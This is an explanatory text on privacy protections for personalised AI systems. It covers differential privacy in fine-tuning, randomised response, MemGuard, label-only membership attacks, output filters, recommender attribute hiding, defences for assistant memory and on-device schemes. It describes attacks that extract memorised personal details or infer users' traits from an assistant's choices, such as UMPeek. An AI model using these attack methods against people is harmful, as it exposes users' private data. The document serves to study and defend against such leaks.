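A hospital or company is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to pretrain one. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text before a planted detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

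After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 recovered 94.7% of the details that had appeared 20 times, and Gemma 2 recovered 88.1% of those that had appeared 10 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models recovered any details in 9,600 attempts. Clipping without noise delayed leakage in some models but did not prevent it. With clipping alone, Llama recovered every detail that had appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 recovered 83.3% of them, compared with 61.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

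The table shows how the noise affected accuracy on two tasks: sorting news stories into four topics and judging which of three logical relations holds between two sentences.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, ε = 5 | Logic, ordinary | Logic, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
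| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

These performance losses are probably larger than they need to be. Noor and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 in every condition to isolate the effect of the noise, but private training works poorly with such small batches. The small batches also make the absence of leakage less impressive, because a model that has barely learned its task is unlikely to have memorised phone numbers.

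The guarantee doesn't explain the result for repeated details. By the group rule, a number that appears 50 times has a budget of 50 × 5 = 250, which is too large to limit anything. The noise evidently blocked more than the proof guarantees, at least against the attacks tested. Ramesh and colleagues observed the same effect, but in their case it was a drawback. When they trained GPT-2 on invented facts with ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

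VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 covers Google's pretraining data but not records added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recovered 45.8% of the details that had appeared 50 times. Conversely, a hospital that fine-tunes a standard model with differential privacy protects its patients but not the people in the original web data.

### Protecting a record or a person

The meaning of ε depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence separately, but a long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document included seven times, the group rule gives ε = 14 and a largest factor of about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will generally be able to supply it.

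User-level differential privacy instead compares training with and without everything that one person contributed. A developer can combine all of a user's gradients into one and clip the result, so that a prolific user has no more influence than anyone else. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice when the developer knows which data came from which user. But a company with a million messages from 10,000 people then has only 10,000 contributions to average, so the same noise can be up to a hundred times as large relative to the patterns the users share.

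Research papers often avoid the issue. For instance, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, assume that every training record comes from a different person. They study how to let people choose different privacy budgets. The training program can use a cautious person's record less often, or clip its gradient more tightly relative to the noise, so the developer needn't give everyone the protection that the most cautious person wants. They advise keeping these choices secret, because someone who asks for unusually strong protection may have a sensitive reason.

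User-level protection doesn't cover what other people write about a user. If ten colleagues mention a user's illness in their own messages, removing that user's messages would leave all ten mentions in the data.

### Conclusions about a population

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without her record, so differential privacy doesn't count the higher premium as a breach. Dwork adds that the finding may help Mary by persuading her to stop smoking.

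The definition of differential privacy incorporates the view that population inference is ordinary science. This explains why private training barely weakened the attacks on ethnicity that Jayaraman and Evans tested. It also means that a company could use private training with ε = 1 to build a classifier that guesses religion from Facebook Likes, and then use it on anyone. The guarantee would protect the volunteers whose records trained the classifier, but the classifier would work almost as well on everyone else as it would without the guarantee.

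### Profiles that a system consults when it answers

Differentially private training doesn't protect a user's profile or memory, which the model receives later as input. An assistant built on a model trained with ε = 1 can still hint at its user's diabetes in an email to a hotel.

A developer can also add noise at this later stage, but it has a much larger effect there because there aren't many records to average over. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores that decide which of 22,880 stored entries a language model looks up before answering. Without noise, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered 55% of questions correctly. At ε = 1 it answered 39% correctly, below the 46% baseline, which is presumably its accuracy without lookup. Accuracy recovered almost fully only at ε = 100 with the larger of the two δ values tested at that budget.

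If the output of any personalised system has a small ε with respect to the user's whole profile, any two users must have nearly the same chance of seeing a given output, which leaves very little room for personalisation.

### Adding noise to the simplified menu

The simplified-menu example shows how this works for an interface with only two versions. Randomised response, a technique that survey researchers have used since the 1960s, lets a person answer a sensitive question truthfully with a fixed probability and falsely otherwise. An application can do the same with its menus. To achieve ε = 1, it shows the version that matches its stored estimate with probability

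e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 73%

and the other version 27% of the time. Whatever the observer sees is then at most 2.7 times as likely under one estimate as under the other.

In the original example, 240 of 1,000 users saw the simplified menu, and 160 of them had low ability. With randomised response, about 380 users see it at any one time, and about 128 of them have low ability. Knowing that a user sees the simplified menu raises the probability that they have low ability from 20% to 34%, compared with 67% without randomised response. If the system's estimates were always right, the probability would rise to 40%, the most that ε = 1 allows from a 20% starting point.

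This protection makes the choice of menu much less accurate. Without noise, 88% of users get the menu that suits them, but with noise only 68% do. Giving everybody the full menu would suit 80% and reveal nothing. Randomised response still gives the simplified menu to 64% of the people who need it, so it could be worthwhile if they benefit greatly and those who don't need it are only mildly inconvenienced. A large loss of accuracy is typical of local differential privacy, in which each person's data receives its own noise before anyone else sees it. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) notes that such methods require little trust but are provably limited in how useful they can be.

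Repeated views weaken the protection quickly. If the application makes a fresh random choice each time, ten views have a total budget of ε = 10. Suppose an observer sees the simplified menu seven times and the full menu three times, a typical result for a user whom the system has judged to have low ability. Each simplified menu multiplies the odds that the system made that judgement by e, and each full menu divides them by e, so the ten views together multiply the odds by e^4, or about 55. The observer can now be 95% sure that the system judged the user to have low ability, and the probability that the user actually has low ability rises to 63%, close to the 67% that a single view would give with no noise.

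The application can avoid this by making the random choice once and storing the result. Later views then add no information, and ε stays at 1. But 27% of users keep seeing the version that contradicts the system's estimate. If the estimate changes and the application makes a new random choice, it uses more of the privacy budget. Another feature with separate noise, such as slower speech, would also add to the total ε, even if it depended on the same estimate.

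### Joint differential privacy

Personalised systems can instead use a weaker guarantee called joint differential privacy. It lets a user's own output depend freely on that user's data, but limits how far the data can affect what everyone else sees. If D and D′ differ only in the data of user i, and M₋ᵢ stands for the outputs shown to all the other users together, the condition is

Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

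A video service could achieve this by calculating a noisy table of which films attract the same viewers and sending it to every user's device. Each device would combine the table with its owner's viewing history, which never leaves the device in exact form. An observer who watched the public lists for changes, as Calandrino and colleagues did, could then learn only a limited amount about any one viewer. Fake accounts wouldn't let the observer exceed this limit, because the condition covers all the other users' outputs at once. The service would still have to limit how often it updated the table. If it released a new table every day with ε = 0.1, the total ε over a year would be 36.5 by simple addition, although better accounting would lower it.

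Joint differential privacy does not limit what a user's own output reveals about them, so it offers no protection against anyone else who sees that output, such as a bystander, an employer or the recipient of an assistant's email.

Even this weaker guarantee can be incompatible with good recommendations. In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) studied services that base recommendations on links between people, when those links may be sensitive. They proved limits on how accurate any differentially private method could be, and concluded that good private recommendations were feasible only for a small share of users or with a lenient privacy budget.

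A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a network with a million members suggests the person who shares the most friends with the user, and the best candidate shares three. Among a million people, there must be a stranger whom the service suggests with a probability of at most about one in a million. If four of the user's friends befriended that stranger, the stranger would become the best candidate, and a reasonably accurate service should suggest them at least half the time. Only four links have changed, so by the group rule the probability can have risen by a factor of at most e^(4ε):

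0.5 ≤ e^(4ε) / 1,000,000, which requires ε ≥ 3.3.

At ε = 1, the service could suggest the new best candidate at most about 0.005% of the time. Users with many connections are easier to serve. If the best candidate already shared 30 friends with the user, another candidate would need 31 new links to overtake them, and an ε of about 0.42 might be enough. For a user with few friends, every useful suggestion depends on a handful of links that are other people's data, so the freedom to use the user's own data doesn't help.

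## Restricting what a system shows

Adding enough noise for strong differential privacy can remove most of the benefit of personalisation, so a developer may prefer to restrict the system's outputs. The developer can withhold a number, block a phrase, offer fewer versions of an interface or keep the user's profile off the company's servers. These restrictions often reduce accuracy less than noise does, but few guarantee privacy. The case for each one therefore depends on which attacks researchers have tried against it.

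### Hiding or altering confidence scores

A classifier usually returns a confidence score for each possible answer, and membership attacks such as LiRA rely on these scores. A developer can round them, hide them and show only the top answer (called the label), or alter them to mislead an attacker.

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) takes the last approach. The developer trains a membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each request, the program looks for a small change to the scores that would make this classifier rate "member" and "non-member" as equally likely, without changing which answer has the highest score. The program then applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. It makes this random choice once per record and repeats the result on later requests, because an observer who saw both versions could work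 out which was genuine.

Without MemGuard, the best attacks were 81% accurate on location records, 74% on hospital records and 63% on images of tissue samples. With enough distortion, the accuracy of every attack on the location records and the images fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. For the location records, this meant shifting an average of about 40 percentage points of confidence between answers, so the scores lost much of their meaning. MemGuard formally guarantees usefulness, in that the label never changes and the average distortion stays within the limit, but it does not guarantee privacy.

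The unchanged label is also MemGuard's weakness. The simplest attack on labels, called the gap attack, answers "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2.

The location classifier correctly classified every training record but only 60% of new ones, so the gap attack would be right 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 74% for the hospital records and about 63% for the images, as good as the best attacks on the unprotected scores, and MemGuard cannot lower any of these figures.

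*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that labels can reveal more than this. The attack makes many slightly altered copies of a record and checks how often the model still labels them correctly. Models tend to classify training records more robustly, so a record that keeps its label through most of the changes was probably in the training data. In a simple two-category model, the distance from a record to the point where the label flips carries the same information as the confidence score, so an observer can rebuild the hidden score from labels alone.

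The table shows the accuracy of the attacks on four data sets. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record and was exactly as accurate with MemGuard as without it.

| Data | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels only, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
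| Census | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The score-based attack did worse against MemGuard than the gap attack, which suggests that it was badly chosen. Its designers had tuned it on undefended models, where high confidence suggests membership, and MemGuard had removed that pattern. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the gap attack as a check, so that a developer does not conclude that a model is private just because a poorly suited attack failed. They expect rounding the scores, or showing only the top few, to fail for the same reason as MemGuard.

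Limiting the number of queries helps only a little. On one set of photographs, label-only attacks matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries, at a cost of roughly $0.25 per record. With fewer than 100 queries, they still beat the gap attack by four points. An observer can also get round a limit by opening several accounts.

Hiding scores may still be worthwhile. The models in these tests had small training sets and overfitted heavily, so the attacks may do worse on other models. *OSLO* (2024), which presents a newer label-only attack, notes that earlier ones found few members at a low false-positive rate. Hiding the scores therefore probably makes it harder to be sure that a particular person's data was used in training, though it doesn't guarantee protection.

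Only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large parameters consistently worked against label-only attacks, and both made the model much less accurate. Private training reduced accuracy least when the researchers started from a model already trained on other data.

### Blocking copied text

A developer can filter a language model's output to block passages from the training data. A typical filter checks the words the model is about to produce against an index of the training text and makes the model choose a different word whenever the next one would complete a match.

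Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built an efficient filter that blocks every exact copy of training text, but they could still extract memorised information from the filtered model. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for a different style, were enough, and sometimes the original prompt worked unchanged. Even a perfect filter for exact copies therefore gives little assurance of privacy. It might block "Anna Kowalski, HIV positive, diagnosed March 2019" but let through "Anna Kowalski was diagnosed with HIV in March 2019". Tests that count only exact copies can likewise miss memorised facts that the model rewords.

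The match length is also hard to choose. If the filter blocks only runs of 50 tokens, it will miss a phone number of about ten tokens, but blocking runs of ten will also stop many ordinary phrases that happen to occur in the training data.

A filter could even help with membership inference. If an observer enters the start of a well-known passage and the model avoids the obvious ending, that is evidence that the full passage is in the index. An assistant that avoids saying a secret number gives the same kind of clue.

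### Showing fewer levels

An adaptive interface reveals less about its estimate of the user if it has fewer versions. One with k versions can reveal at most log₂ k bits per view, so two versions reveal at most 1 bit and three at most 1.58. The interface reaches this limit only if the versions are equally common and the trait alone determines which one appears.

The limit is looser than it sounds. After 20 questions, the adaptive test described earlier has a standard error of 0.45, and even its exact estimate carries only

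½ × log₂(1 + 1/0.45²) ≈ 1.3 bits

about the person's true ability. A ceiling of 1.58 bits does not rule out a leak of that size. The actual leak from three levels is smaller, however. Suppose the test had questions at only three difficulties, −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and always chose the one nearest its estimate. An observer who saw the current question would learn about 0.84 bits, roughly a third less than from the exact estimate.

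This restriction would lengthen the test only slightly. For the 93% of people with an ability between −1.8 and 1.8, the nearest difficulty is at most 0.6 away, where a question supplies about 0.23 units of information instead of 0.25. The test would need at most about 22 questions to be as precise as a fully adaptive test with 20. Coarser levels would do more harm in an interface that has to fit the user closely, such as one that sizes buttons for someone with a tremor.

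Where the levels are divided matters as well as how many there are. Suppose an application gives a simplified version to the tenth of users with the lowest ability, an advanced version to the top tenth and a standard version to everyone else. If its estimates of ability were perfect, it would leak 0.92 bits per user on average, well below the limit. But the simplified version would reveal that everyone who received it was in the lowest tenth. Three equal groups would leak more on average but reveal less about each of those people.

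Several coarse features can also reveal a user's trait more precisely when combined. If ten features each have three levels, and each uses different cut-offs on the same estimate, together they can sort users into 21 bands. Changes over time also reveal information, because a user who keeps switching between two levels must have an estimate close to the cut-off. A developer can reduce both leaks by using the same cut-offs for every feature and changing level only when the estimate has moved well past a cut-off, but the interface will then fit some users badly.

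### Changing recommendation lists

A recommender can replace some items on a list with others of the same kind. Zhang and Liu tested this against their own attack, RAPI. On film recommendations, the attack's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.9% for gender, from 37.1% to 36.9% for age and from 15.4% to 15.1% for occupation. The drops were probably small because replacing one romantic comedy with another doesn't change the overall taste the list reflects, which the attack relies on. For gender, the attack also had little advantage to lose, because always answering "man" would be right about 72% of the time.

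A more ambitious approach is to train the recommender to hide chosen traits. Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, built a system called RAP from two competing networks. One recommends items. The other plays the attacker and tries to predict a user's gender, age group and occupation from the items they have rated and the new ones recommended to them. The recommender learns to minimise

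recommendation error − α × attacker's error,

so it improves by choosing items that suit the user and also by choosing items that mislead the attacker. The number α sets how much the second aim counts. The two networks take turns to train, so the attacker keeps adapting to the recommender's latest choices.

The researchers tested RAP on 943 MovieLens users. They removed 45 ratings from each test user's history, added 45 recommended films and had a separate neural network infer the traits. The table shows the network's AUC and the share of the top 35 recommendations that matched films the user had rated.

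| System | Gender | Age group | Occupation | Matching recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14.5% |
| Noise added to ratings | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 5.5% |
| RAP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 14.2% |

RAP appears to hide gender and age almost completely with hardly any loss of recommendation quality, but the test favours it in several ways. The separate attacker was trained only on rating histories that RAP had not altered. A real observer could collect lists from volunteers who use the protected service and train on those. MemGuard looked strong under similar conditions. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested a classifier that was trained against a membership attacker, much as RAP is trained against an attribute attacker. Score-based attacks on it were within three points of random guessing, while label-only attacks did significantly better.

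The ordinary recommender's AUCs are also identical whether the researchers replaced 35, 40 or 45 films, which suggests that the attack on it used each user's full original history. If so, part of RAP's apparent protection comes from deleting real ratings. The AUCs also have no clear baseline, because this version of the measure pools all the categories of a trait. An observer who simply ranked common occupations above rare ones would score well above 0.5.

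RAP also hides nothing from the operator, who must know the traits being hidden, at least for the users it trains on. It protects only the traits that the operator names. When Beigi and colleagues trained it to hide gender alone and replaced 35 films, the attacker's AUC for age was 0.68, compared with 0.54 when RAP was hiding all three traits.

In a newer test of this approach, Zhang and Liu attacked FairMI, a recommender designed to keep private traits out of its internal description of each user. When inferring gender, the best attack using only the list fell from 71.0% to 57.3% accuracy, while RAPI's accuracy with the most outside information fell from 76.4% to 73.9%.

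Both results are hard to interpret. An attack with 57.3% accuracy does worse than always answering "man", so it may have been a poor attack. RAPI lost more than half of its small lead over that baseline, but with so few test users the change could be due to chance. Still, the evidence suggests that the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defence.

### Checking an assistant's replies

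Telling an assistant to be discreet reduces what it discloses directly much more than what can be inferred from its responses. Li and colleagues therefore tested three stronger defences against their attack, UMPeek, which uses ordinary questions and tests guesses about the user across several tasks.

The first defence, PrivacyChecker, checks before each reply whether sharing the information would be appropriate in that context. The second, a "theory of mind" defence, assesses how the person asking could use the reply. The third compares the assistant's actual choice with the one it would have made without any information about the user. It adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds further choices once the total passes a threshold.

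The table shows the results after up to 16 follow-up requests. The first column is UMPeek's average F1 for recovering stored facts, which is about 0.49 with no defence. The other columns show how well the assistant performed on four sets of tasks, each with its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Facts recovered | Preference questions | Everyday tasks | Use of tools | Questions about past chats |
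|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Comparison with unpersonalised choice | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

UMPeek still scored about 65% of its undefended level against PrivacyChecker and 90% against the theory-of-mind defence. The comparison defence cut UMPeek's score to 0.187, about 38% of the undefended level, but made the assistant worse at its tasks. PrivacyChecker reduced task performance even more on two of the four collections.

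The first two defences check one reply at a time, so they can miss evidence that builds up across replies. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian, and a defence allows any reply that at most doubles the odds of a private fact. Choosing a vegetarian restaurant for a user might double the odds that they are vegetarian, which raises the probability to only 18%. If the assistant then chooses a caterer, a recipe, a cookery class and a hotel, and each choice independently doubles the odds again, the five replies multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 78%, even though each reply met the limit.

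The running total contributed very little in the experiment, although it should solve this problem. On a smaller set of cases, the comparison defence allowed a score of 0.179 with the running total and 0.190 without it. When the researchers removed the comparison instead, the score rose to 0.242 and task performance fell on all four collections. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the assistant's recommendation with what it would have told a stranger. A recommendation for a vegetarian restaurant doesn't look private on its own, but it stands out if the assistant would have recommended a steakhouse to a stranger.

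The score of 0.187 may also overstate the protection. UMPeek used only the choices that the defence released, not the fact that others were withheld. A more careful observer might notice that an assistant recommends hotels freely but stops recommending restaurants, and conclude that it has stored something about food. Replacing the personalised choice with the unpersonalised one would be less conspicuous than withholding it. The facts that UMPeek did recover under the comparison defence also predicted the assistant's choices on new tasks about as well as those recovered under the other two defences.

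A more permissive threshold improved the assistant's performance on all four collections but increased recovery on three of them. No threshold stopped recovery while keeping the assistant's performance as high as it was without the defence.

### Keeping the profile away from the server

The restrictions so far protect users from outsiders, but the operator still holds the user model. Adapting the system on the user's own device can keep that model from the operator too, if the device stores the profile, calculates the estimate and sends nothing about either to the server. This is practical for adapting menus and button sizes, which takes little computing power.

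Personalising answers on the user's own device is harder for AI assistants, because a phone or laptop can run only a fairly small language model. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) measured the resulting loss in answer quality on a set of questions where the best answer depends on who is asking. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the user's particular needs.

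| Set-up | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with the profile | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Large model on the server, without the profile | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| P³, combining the two | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Large model on the server, with the profile | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The small model had 3 or 4 billion parameters and did slightly worse than a larger model that knew nothing about the user. Running the larger Qwen model on the device would need 32.4 GB of graphics memory, which few people have.

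P³ divides the work between the two models:

1. The server's model receives the user's question, but not the profile, and drafts the next ten tokens of an answer.
2. The small model on the device reads the question and relevant parts of the profile, then checks each token in turn. It accepts a token if it considers it at least 5% as likely as its own first choice.
3. At the first token that fails this test, it substitutes its own choice and discards the rest of the draft.
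4. The device replaces any email addresses, phone numbers and similar details from the profile with a placeholder, then sends the approved text back to the server, which continues from there.

The small model wrote about 9% of the final text, yet P³ scored 92% to 94% of what the server's model scored with the full profile. An answer took 23.6 seconds on average, including 4.9 seconds on the device. The tests used openly available models because commercial services such as GPT and Gemini did not let a user's device interrupt and edit an answer this way.

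To measure the privacy loss, Salemi and Zamani gave an AI model the information visible to the server and asked it to choose a user's attribute, such as occupation, religion or location, from five options. The model was right 55% of the time with the question alone and 58.5% when the P³ answer was added. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the model scored 100% with the full profile. In a second test, the model picked the user's profile from five similar ones 22.5% of the time with the question alone and 24% with the P³ answer added.

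These increases are small, but each test had only 200 cases, too few to reliably distinguish a slight leak from none. The attacker saw only the question and the finished answer. The operator of a real server would also see which of the server's words the device had rejected and what had replaced them, and could compare these edits over hundreds of conversations. P³ therefore needs testing against an attacker who uses these edits.

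The 55% shows how much can leak even if the profile stays private. Some of it may be imputation from common patterns, but the content of a question often reveals its author. Paraphrasing the questions beforehand made little difference. When the four alternative profiles were random instead of similar, the question alone was enough to pick the right profile almost every time.

Users can also remove clues from their text before they share it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a program in which one language model explains how it would infer a trait, then another rewrites the phrases the first model relied on. Across two sets of invented comments, three commercial models inferred 57% to 71% of traits correctly from the original text and 24% to 42% from the rewritten text.

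The protection varied greatly by trait. In tests with an open model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth, but only from 51% to 41% for income. For gender, it fell from 79% to 53%. Yan and colleagues consider the gender result a weakness of rewriting, though 53% is close to what guessing would achieve if the writers included similar numbers of men and women.

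Adding certain short strings of text to a comment can make a model refuse to infer anything from it. Combined with rewriting, this cut correct inferences on several open models to below 5%. However, finding such a string requires access to the model's word probabilities, and an observer could delete the string before running the attack.

### How the options compare

The last column of the table distinguishes privacy guarantees from guarantees about something narrower. Randomised response, which deliberately shows some users the wrong version, would have a true privacy guarantee in that column, but it would greatly reduce accuracy.

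| Restriction | What it hides | From whom | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scores (MemGuard) | Signs of membership in the scores | People who query the model | Distorted scores | Labels stay the same; none for privacy |
| Labels only | All confidence scores | People who query the model | Users can't see how sure the model is | None |
| Filter on copied text | Exact copies of training text | People who prompt the model | Some harmless phrases blocked | No exact copies, but altered ones can pass |
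| Fewer levels | The exact estimate | Anyone who sees the screen | A looser fit to the user | A maximum number of bits per view |
| Substitute items | Some of the user's actual recommendations | Anyone who sees the list | Less suitable items | None |
| Adversarial training (RAP) | Traits that the operator names | Anyone who sees the user's items | Slightly worse lists; operator must collect the traits | None |
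| Comparison with unpersonalised choices | Choices that depend on the user | People who deal with the assistant | Worse task performance | None |
| Adaptation wholly on the device | The whole profile | The operator | A weaker model or costly hardware | The operator receives nothing, if nothing leaves the device |
| P³ | The profile, apart from what the edits reveal | The operator | Slower answers, slightly less personal | None |
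| Rewriting text (TRACE) | Clues in the user's own words | Anyone who reads the text | Some loss of meaning | None |

A developer can combine restrictions that protect against different observers. For example, a tutoring program could keep its estimate of a pupil's ability on the pupil's tablet and offer exercises at only three levels, so that the company never receives the estimate and classmates see only the pupil's broad level. The tablet would have to download the exercises for all three levels, because if it downloaded only those the pupil needed, the company could work out the level from its download records.
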